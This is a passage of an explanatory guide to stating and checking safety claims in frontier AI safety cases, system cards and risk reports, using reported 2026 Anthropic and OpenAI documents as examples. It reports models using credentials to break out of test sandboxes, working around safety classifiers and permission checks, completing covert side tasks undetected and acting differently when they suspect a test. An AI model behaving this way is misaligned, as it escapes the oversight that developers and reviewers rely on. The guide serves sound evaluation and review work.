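# How to state and check safety claims in safety cases and system cards for frontier AI

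## Safety cases, system cards and the claims they make

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish several kinds of document about their safety. The most familiar is the system card, which a developer releases with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, which sets risk thresholds and commits the developer to certain steps when a model reaches them. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risk from its models is, and outsiders sometimes review the argument. All four documents contain claims, which are statements about a system, its tests or its safeguards that can be true or false.

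Developers write all four, but for different readers. Safety cases follow the most formal path. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe three stages. The developer produces the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) add, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that the reviewing team and the decision-maker can each reject the case and return it to its writer with comments. In the same paper, they expect safety cases to be most useful inside companies for now, and not only at launch. For example, if someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) on social media, an incident team could reread the launch safety case and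 judge whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

| Document | What it covers | Who reads it | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | The developer's staff, regulators, the public | Which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability |
| System card | One model, at release | Users, researchers, regulators | Whether and how to use the model |
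| Risk report | A developer's models up to a stated date | The developer's leadership, outside reviewers, the public | Whether present safeguards keep the risk low enough |
| Safety case | One system in one setting | A reviewer, then a board, regulator or other decision-maker | Whether to go ahead with training, deployment or another step |

Safety frameworks and safety cases are easy to mix up, because a developer often uses one to write the other. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company set two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. (The policy is still moving: Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI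 Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was looking to revise it. OpenAI (2026) had by then also published a Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements.)

A developer could follow such a policy fully and still have no safety case. As Buhl and colleagues point out, the developer must show that a model falls below a threshold and also justify that threshold, by explaining why a model below it is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

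### Claim, evidence and argument step

To show that a system is safe, a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. An argument step is the stated reason that particular evidence supports a particular claim. Writers most easily leave out the argument, because it tends to seem obvious to them.

Suppose a baker tells a school that a birthday cake is safe for a child with a nut allergy. The evidence is the recipe, which lists no nuts. The argument step is that a cake with no nuts in its recipe has no nuts in it. Writing that step down makes its weakness easy to see, because the baker may have made almond biscuits in the same mixer an hour earlier. The recipe is valid evidence, but it isn't enough to show that the cake is safe.

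In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to the same gap in a published AI framework. The framework rests the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If testers had tried and failed to get such an attack out of the model, for example, that would support the claim only if they were skilled and had given the model the tools a real attacker would give it, so the claim would also need an argument that they met these conditions.

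Buhl and colleagues say a complete safety case has four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the top-level claims that must hold for the system to count as safe enough. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid. For the cake, the objective might be that no slice contains more than a certain amount of nut protein, and the scope might be cakes from one kitchen that uses one supplier's flour. If the baker changes supplier, the old case no longer applies, even if the new cake is just as safe.

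Their sketch of a case for an AI system is more exacting. Its objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope specifies the model's size, how its developer trained it, and that anyone with a free online account can use it while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. It also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools) and for some further training. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

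The sketch uses an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm, even if it tried to. It divides this claim into a series of capability red lines and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them. The evidence includes expert consultation on where the red lines should lie, the evaluation results and the script that produced them, a report by external red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its faults), and a forecast of how far later enhancements could raise the model's capabilities. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case would be sound. The hardest step is probably from the red lines to the objective, since it is difficult to see how capability tests alone could establish a figure as small as one in ten million.

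Safety cases also place the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The conclusion must be about outcomes. The statement that a developer tested a model with the best available techniques describes a process, and it can be true even if the model is not safe enough.

Readers of these documents often confuse four questions: whether a claim is clear, whether the developer cites evidence for it, whether that evidence supports it, and whether it is true. The cake example shows the differences. "This cake is safe" is unclear because it doesn't specify for whom or at what level of nut protein. "This cake contains no nuts, as the recipe shows" is clear and cites evidence, but the recipe doesn't rule out traces of nuts from the mixer. The claim may still be true if the baker washed the mixer. A laboratory test of one slice would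 be much better evidence, but another slice could still contain a crumb of walnut.

Reviewers' access to information limits which of these questions they can answer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* states at the outset that they worked from the company's internal text alone. They could judge whether the evidence, as Anthropic described it, supported the claims, but they had much less to go on in judging whether the description was accurate.

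### Where the documents come from

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for each product. After several accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases spread as the alternative, including to defence, aerospace and, more recently, software and autonomous vehicles. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which AISI quoted when it set out its plans in 2024, a safety case should be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment.

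Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics say a good safety case is very difficult to write or review, so a bad one can give false assurance. Safety engineers call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety".

System cards, unlike safety cases, developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and its measured performance across different conditions and groups of people. OpenAI published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023, which covered misuse and the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. Because the form began as documentation,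 a developer can write a long and careful card without ever stating why the results show that the system is safe enough.

By 2024 two frontier developers had begun to borrow from the older tradition. AISI noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of policies for ASL-4, a high tier in its safety framework, and that Google DeepMind had made a safety case with red-team validation one of its levels of mitigation. AISI warned that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those at the time, and proposed starting with sketches of the argument for particular safety methods. In their later post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues still held that nobody could write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Their list of unsolved problems begins with how to specify the top-level claim, and also includes which formal notation to use and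 how to quantify confidence in an argument.

### Documents of 2026

Few of the documents that developers publish in 2026 are safety cases in the strict sense. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but a system card is a safety case only if it also argues that the results are sufficient to show the model is safe enough. Where that argument is missing, the reader has to reconstruct it. Usually the argument is that the model scored below a threshold in the developer's framework, the developer regards models below that threshold as safe enough, and so this model is safe enough. The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, and the justification for that premise, if the developer has written one, may be in another document.

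Anthropic comes closer to the strict form in its risk reports. In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) begins its argument under the heading "Claims and core argument" and makes eight numbered claims, several with numbered subclaims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and it has four subclaims. Anthropic considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and somewhat unlikely given its experiments with deliberately adversarial training. It also considers it somewhat unlikely that training the models in question produced pervasive misalignment, and unlikely, given its alignment assessment, that severe misalignment is present.

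None of the four subclaims is enough on its own to support "very unlikely". The conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Because the argument is written down, a reviewer can find and test that step, which would otherwise be hard.

The report still differs from a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it. It covers several models rather than one system in one setting. Its numbered claims rate harm as low, unlikely or likely to be mitigated, but the writer of a safety case must also state what level of risk is acceptable. Reviewers can reach different verdicts on how large a risk is and whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's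 early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, states that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The document gives guidelines for writing such documentation but does not present a safety case for any model.

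Several of the guidelines concern the evidence a safety case would need. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes tamper-proof storage for records of AI agents' actions, repeated red-team attacks on the sandboxes that contain the models, and thresholds that would block a run if a model too often recognised that it was being tested. Other guidelines cover who can stop a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by a Chinese technology site, lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers, each with a veto. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

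These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Feakins and colleagues criticize research on frontier AI safety cases for focusing mostly on the decision to deploy. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the argument that the engine is safe.

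OpenAI has since moved some way towards that practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also describes safety cases as a process the company has already introduced. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports OpenAI's statement that every research job that runs a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. So within two months the company had gone from describing safety cases as a distant ideal to using the term for working documents.

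Whether those documents are safety cases in the strict sense depends on their contents, which few outsiders will see. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Transluce, will receive safety case documentation, according to terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but it will not be able to publish results about internal-only models. Another, Apollo Research, will look for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and will assess four claims about it. Two of these are that training did not incentivise subversion and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo would need training records to check the first and tests of OpenAI's monitoring to check the second, and it could well find that only one holds.

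## Splitting a safety statement into separate claims

Apollo can reach four separate verdicts on subversion because it assesses four separate claims. Readers of a system card usually get a paragraph instead, which often contains bundled claims. A bundled claim joins several claims in one statement, so a reader can think that support for one part supports the whole. The remedy is to rewrite it as discrete claims, each of which asserts one thing about one identified system under stated conditions and can therefore receive its own verdict.

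Suppose a garage returns a car with the note "We checked the brakes and tyres, and your car is ready for winter." The note contains three claims: the garage checked the brakes, it checked the tyres, and the car is ready for winter. The mechanic's worksheet would support the first two, but it wouldn't show that the car is ready for winter, because the battery might be about to fail.

Requirements engineers, who specify what a product must do before it is built, have useful tests for sentences like these. A good requirement is singular (it states one thing), unambiguous (it has one reading) and verifiable (someone could find out whether the product meets it). "Your car is ready for winter" fails all three tests. "On 3 November, each tyre on this car had at least 3 mm of tread" does much better. The garage could split that sentence into one claim per tyre, but this would gain little, since the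 mechanic measures all four with the same gauge and the owner would go back to the garage whichever tyre was worn. A writer can usually stop splitting when the parts rest on the same evidence and readers would act the same way whichever part failed.

### Finding the joins

Claims joined by conjunctions such as "and", "but" and "while" are easier to spot than claims made in relative clauses and adjectives. A developer who writes "our robust filters, which block all weapons requests, ran throughout the test" is claiming that the filters ran throughout the test, that they are robust and that they block every weapons request. A log of the test would support only the first claim.

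Summaries often combine several areas of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives one overall conclusion for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. The conclusion begins with the claim that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. This claim needs to be split into at least one per area, because a model could stay behind the frontier in biology and pass it in AI research. A claim about capability also fits misalignment poorly, because a less capable model can be more inclined to work against its developer.

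A comparison between two systems can combine several safety claims in one sentence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers sample wording for claiming that a system is at least as safe as its previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks and consistency metrics. This is two claims, because a new version could improve on misuse and get worse on consistency. The word "relevant" also leaves the writer free to choose the benchmarks afterwards. Even if both claims hold, they show that the new system is safe only if the old one was. When Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, they found that comparative claims frequently relied on a baseline without defining how well its own safety had been established or how many failures would be tolerable.

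### Naming the system and fixing the conditions

It can be hard to tell which system a claim is about. In Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both names refer to the same model weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as the same model with more permissive safeguards, and in another as having no safeguards. For some tests, Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

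These differences matter more for some claims than for others. A model that cannot do something without safeguards almost certainly cannot do it with them, so a finding of inability in the unprotected version also applies to the protected one. But a finding that the protected version refuses a question does not apply to the unprotected one, since Mythos 5.1 might answer a question that Fable 5.1 refuses.

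A claim about refusals should also identify whether the model or an outside filter is refusing, a distinction Lee and colleagues make. Someone who stole the model's weights would get its learned refusals but not the filter. An outside filter can also mean that a different model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the classifiers (automatic filters) on the newer Fable 5.2 block a biology request, Anthropic serves a response from Opus 5. A harmless answer attributed to Fable 5.2 could therefore have come from Opus 5.

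Conditions need the same care. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, list every frontier safety claim in an inventory. Authors would attach a scope statement with four parts:

- the system they evaluated, such as a training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or the version that users get;
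- the environment, such as an offline test or live use;
- the other components present, such as monitoring, scoring software and human escalation;
- the uncertainty, such as errors by the model that grades the answers, or a model's awareness that it is under test.

Their invented example of an inventory also shows how easily a claim can go wrong, and how listing claims separately makes the faults easy to see. The hypothetical paper's title says that a training method reduces the help a model gives with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to below a critical threshold. One listed claim is that the trained model stays under the threshold on 2,400 prompts. Another is that the training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%. The rate rises, so "reduces" is presumably a mistake for "raises", and a reader who skipped the numbers would get the result backwards. Neither claim compares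 how much the model helps before and after training, so neither supports the word "reduces" in the title.

Splitting can also remove context that a reader needs. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also found that safety instructions in the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model) improved the model's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai. Quoting only the first finding would unduly alarm users of claude.ai, while a company that uses the model without those instructions would be wrongly reassured if it saw only the second. Each claim therefore needs to state its conditions, as in "without the claude.ai system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests more often than [named earlier model]."

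### Results, interpretations and judgements about risk

System cards often combine a measurement, an inference and a decision about risk in one sentence. For example, a gauge might show that a car's tyres have 3 mm of tread. The mechanic infers that they will grip on snow, and the owner decides that the car is safe enough for a mountain pass. The inference or the decision can be wrong even if the steps before it are right.

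For example, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are results. The claim that the new model is less inclined to break out of sandboxes is an interpretation, and the claim that the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations is low is a judgement about risk.

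Even if the results are accurate, the interpretation could be wrong. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and also uses evidence from monitoring, outside tests and research into the model's internals. If the low rating depends on those other sources, a reader needs them listed under the judgement, because the sandbox figures can't support it alone.

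The evidence at the bottom of such a chain is sometimes quite thin. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this verdict on capability, and therefore on risk, rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic can prove from its records what the 16 people answered, but whether they were right about the model is a separate claim.

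To separate results from judgements, Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim normative if its authors use it to support a deployment decision, a conclusion that a threshold has or has not been crossed, or a conclusion that a safeguard is adequate. A benchmark score on its own is descriptive, but it becomes part of a normative claim when the authors use it to show that a model is ready for release.

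### What would show the claim false?

Anyone who writes a claim should be able to describe a finding that would refute it. Anthropic states that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Only a record that Anthropic had found such evidence would refute that statement. Readers probably care more about the similar-sounding claim that no such jailbreak exists, which a single example from anyone would refute. Months of failed attacks are conclusive evidence for the claim about Anthropic's search but only partial evidence that no jailbreak exists.

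Recording what each piece of evidence leaves open is one way to keep such claims apart. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a form with six fields for the records that AI agents leave behind. The event is what happened, and the property is what the record supports about it. The mechanism is how the record supports the property, and the assumptions are what must be true for it to do so. The limitation is what the evidence does not establish, and the threat scope is the danger that the claim addresses. In the table, the middle column follows Brömme's example and the right-hand column applies the form to Anthropic's statement about jailbreaks.

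| Field | Approval of an agent's action | Jailbreak statement for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A person approves the action | Testers attack Fable 5.1's safeguards |
| Property | Someone recorded an approval | Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
| Mechanism | A signed record, a reference to earlier records and a digital fingerprint lodged elsewhere | Tests by Anthropic and by outsiders |
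| Assumptions | The approver's key is valid and the logging works | The testers have the skill and time of real attackers, and rate severity consistently |
| Limitation | The approver may have lacked authority or chosen badly | Such a jailbreak may still exist |
| Threat scope | Someone later denies or alters the approval | A member of the public attacks the safeguards (but not theft of the weights) |

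The limitation field is probably the most useful of the six, since developers have the least incentive to volunteer this information. Brömme's model is a single author's draft, though, and he offers no test of it. It also has no rules yet for combining claims or expressing confidence in them.

Brömme adds a measure for claims that rest on monitoring. If a policy requires certain events to be recorded, coverage is C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have been recorded and M is the number that were. If agents made 200 privileged tool calls and the log holds 190 of them, coverage is 95%. The count of 200 must come from a source other than the log, because a count taken from the log would also leave out the ten missing calls and give a coverage of 100%.

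The same problem affects published incident rates. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output from the model). To turn this into a claim about how often the model behaves this way, Anthropic would also need to report what share of completions it monitors and what share of incidents the monitoring catches. If the monitoring caught half of the incidents, the true rate would be twice the reported one.

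### A worked example: chemical and biological thresholds

The summary of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a passage of two sentences and 74 words on chemical and biological risks. In paraphrase, it reads:

> Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, so it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesise a known weapon. The model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for functionally replacing rare experts, whose scarcity is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about this judgement. It is deploying Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

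The table splits the passage into separate claims and adds two that are missing from the passage but needed for a decision to release the models. Several rows mention proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity in testing.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Finding that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesise a known chemical weapon | A trial in which novices attempt proxy tasks in chemistry, with and without the model | Novices with the model do no better than novices without it |
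| The same holds for a known biological weapon | A separate trial with proxy tasks in biology | The same finding in the biology trial |
| Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 cannot functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Proxy tasks for expert and non-expert teams, with a failing score fixed in advance | A team without such an expert passes the fixed score with the model's help |
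| Scarcity of rare experts is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons | Histories of weapons programmes and structured interviews with specialists | Most programmes had the experts but failed for lack of materials, money or laboratory skill |
| Anthropic's assessors have a stated level of confidence in each capability verdict | Estimates that the assessors recorded before the release decision | The records show a different level |
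| Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it used for Fable 5 | Configuration records for both models | The classifiers or their blocking thresholds differ |
| *Omitted:* these safeguards keep the chemical and biological risk from Fable 5.1 acceptably low | Attacks on the safeguards as they run on Fable 5.1, and a stated level of acceptable risk | Testers repeatedly obtain serious help with a weapon |
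| *Omitted:* vetting keeps Mythos 5.1 away from people who want to build weapons | Vetting records and trial applications under false identities | A false applicant gains access |

"Without safeguards" is an interpretation. The original refers only to "the model", which makes most sense if Anthropic means the model's underlying capabilities. "Judgement" is ambiguous too, because the uncertainty could apply to CB-1, to CB-2 or to both. A reader outside the company can't resolve this, so Anthropic should write the separate claims itself or at least have the chance to correct them.

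The summary omits detail from the threshold definitions. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, gives a fuller definition of CB-1, which covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could help a novice synthesise a weapon but not deploy it would meet the short definition of CB-1 but not the full one.

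According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now applies to a model that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a claim that a model falls short of CB-2 should still name the version of the definition, especially if someone might compare it with a claim about an older model.

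MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, concludes that the CB-2 verdict depends mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model did not provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. These are sensible things to look for, but they don't show how much better the model would have to be to cross the threshold.

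That question came up again in November, when Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions made with that model if they didn't have it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the model does not reach CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that, say, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing it, readers would know what result would falsify the claim. Without such a number, Anthropic could explain away a 4 next time and a 5 the time after that.

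A good reply is that dangerous expertise may not reduce to a score. A team could write a feasible plan for a trivial weapon, or a brilliant plan that fails on one detail, and a fixed cutoff would misclassify both. But Anthropic could still describe in words what would change its mind, such as a team without specialists producing a plan that two independent specialists would be willing to follow.

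In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model *has* CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic *treats* the model as having them. Treating a model as dangerous is a precaution that a developer can take without proving anything about the model, whereas saying that it has dangerous capabilities is a factual claim that someone could refute. If novices gained nothing from Opus 5.5 in a trial, Anthropic's precaution would still have been reasonable, but the same result for Mythos 5.1 would show that its judgement was wrong.

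Being below a capability threshold also doesn't mean that a model's risk is low. In its June card, of which *Claude Fable 5* is an online copy, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, though by a much less clear margin than earlier models. In the same passage, Anthropic states that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The rewritten passage is several times longer than the original. If Anthropic rewrote every paragraph of a card more than 200 pages long this way, few people would read the result. But the table can go in an appendix instead of replacing the summary, and it needs to cover only the claims on which the release decision depends, so a typical score for coding ability doesn't need its own falsifier.

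### When a split is sound

A list of subclaims can be clear and still not be equivalent to the statement it replaced. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) study how to judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. They have a language model divide the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims. Each subclaim must be necessary for the parent claim, and together they must be sufficient, so the parent G is true exactly when every subclaim is true (G ≡ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ). For an agent that had to fix a bug, the subclaims might be that it resolved the reported bug and that it introduced no new defects.

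Two questions are enough to test a split:

1. Could the parent be true while one of the subclaims is false? If so, that subclaim isn't necessary.
2. Could every subclaim be true while the parent is false? If so, a step is missing.

The parent claim "releasing Fable 5.1 creates no unacceptable chemical or biological risk" might be given two subclaims, that the model falls short of CB-2 and that it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. These subclaims are reasons to believe the parent, but they don't divide it into parts. The parent could be true even if the model exceeded CB-2, provided the safeguards were strong enough. It could also be false even if both subclaims were true, because the safeguards might fail to stop a novice from getting help with a known weapon.

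A safety argument can include reasons, but it needs a step linking them to its conclusion. Here, that step would be the claim that the risk from any model below CB-2 is acceptable with safeguards of this strength, and that claim would need its own evidence.

The card for Opus 5.5 has a smaller gap of the same kind. Anthropic reports that the model did not improve on several of the weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. "Several" isn't "all". The conclusion follows if any one of the weaknesses is enough to disqualify a model, but if only the full set was disqualifying, it doesn't. One more sentence would settle which Anthropic meant. (The argument also depends on findings in another card, so a reader has to check those as well.)

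Splitting a safety statement can also hide interactions between claims. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception. In another test, the model was among the most capable Anthropic had assessed at completing covert side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A reviewer who checked these claims one at a time could mark both as true and miss that the skill at covert tasks weakens the evidence from monitoring. The writer can address this by stating the interaction as a separate claim, such as "the monitoring would detect strategic deception by a model with Mythos 5.1's skill at covert tasks". Nobody can list every interaction, but a writer can at least check whether each claim, if true, would make any of the others less credible.

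### The arithmetic of joint confidence

Suppose that a safety statement is equivalent to five subclaims and that a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others, the reviewer's confidence in the whole should be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

So five claims that each look nearly certain leave almost a one in four chance that something in the statement is false.

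Claims about one model are seldom independent in practice, but however the five subclaims depend on each other, the probability that all of them are true lies between 75% and 95%. Each subclaim has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two are ever false together, so these chances add up to 5 × 5% = 25%, and the whole statement has a 75% chance of being true. In the best case, all five are false in exactly the same circumstances, perhaps because they all rest on one faulty test, and the whole statement has a 95% chance of being true.

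| Number of subclaims | Confidence in each | Whole, if independent | Whole, whatever the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75–95% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50–95% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0–95% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 95–99% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 80–99% |

A developer that wants 95% confidence in a statement with five independent subclaims needs about 99% confidence in each. A missing step from the subclaims to the conclusion counts as another subclaim. If the five subclaims merit 95% confidence each but that step merits only 80%, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 62%, assuming the step is also independent.

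Splitting a safety statement doesn't change how likely it is to be true, so it doesn't penalise careful writers. If a reviewer gives a paragraph 95% and then gives each of its five independent claims 95%, she has to revise one estimate or the other, because the five claims multiply to about 77%. The main risk is multiplying overlapping claims as if they were independent. If a mechanic is 95% confident in each of four tyres, this method gives 81% for all four, even though the main doubt may be about the one gauge used to check them. A better method is to take the claims in order and estimate how likely each would be if all the earlier ones were true. If the gauge was accurate for the first tyre, confidence in the others should rise well above 95%, and the product will be higher.

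King and colleagues have some evidence that judging the parts separately improves estimates. They tested their method on 495 runs of software and office tasks, where they could check whether the agent had succeeded. They compared three ways of using a language model as the judge. When the model reasoned about the parts but gave one overall confidence, its stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by 38 percentage points on average. Writing out the full list of subclaims and evidence first, but still giving one overall figure, reduced the gap only to 35 points. Rating each subclaim separately and multiplying the ratings reduced it to 10 points.

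This result might not carry over to safety claims. The judges were initially far too confident, and multiplication lowers every estimate, so some of the improvement may have come simply from lowering the estimates. The method was also slightly worse than the approach with no written list at ranking successful runs above failed ones. Running the tests shows whether an agent's bug fix passes them, but nobody can run a test that settles whether a model's catastrophic risk is low.

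The product rule also gives the wrong answer when subclaims are separate reasons for the same conclusion, as most of the four subclaims under Claim 3 in Anthropic's August risk report are. Together, such reasons should raise confidence in the conclusion, but multiplying their probabilities would lower it. A reviewer has to know whether the argument needs all of its subclaims or only some of them before doing any arithmetic.

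### Trivial claims and summary judgements

If reviewers score documents by the share of claims that pass a check, developers will have a reason to add easy claims. A card could contain 19 well-supported claims about dates, model names and benchmark scores, and one unsupported claim that the safeguards are sufficient. It would score 95% despite failing on the claim that matters most. This problem could be common if, as Vishwarupe and colleagues argue, the most consequential claims in frontier AI safety are often the least reproducible. Reviewers should instead mark the claims on which a decision depends and report the verdict on each one.

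Summary judgements are still legitimate after a safety statement has been split into separate claims. A board deciding on a release needs one answer, and some of the evidence will always require judgement. thezvi describes Anthropic's decisions on thresholds as "a function of vibes", yet thinks most of them turn out well. A summary judgement is fair if the writer presents it as a judgement, lists the claims it rests on, explains how they combine and identifies the weakest. It shouldn't express more confidence than those claims together support.

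The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report follows much of this pattern. It presents numbered claims, then assessments of specific pathways to harm, a list of limitations and finally an overall rating. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is especially useful because the other claims can cover only the dangers Anthropic thought of. The overall rating also needs a claim that Anthropic hasn't overlooked an important danger, and many developers leave that claim unstated.

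A few claims in the report still combine separate assertions. Under Claim 5.4, catastrophic harm from use of the models outside the company is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, and is somewhat likely to be mitigated. The comparison could be correct even if the mitigation failed, so a reviewer would do better to judge the two separately.

Linking a summary to the claims behind it is most useful when the summary changes. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The card updates its numbered claims in a section just before the new rating. A reader can use that section to look for the claims that this behaviour weakened, and ask whether it should also have weakened any that Anthropic left unchanged.

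## Citing other documents, earlier models and withheld evidence

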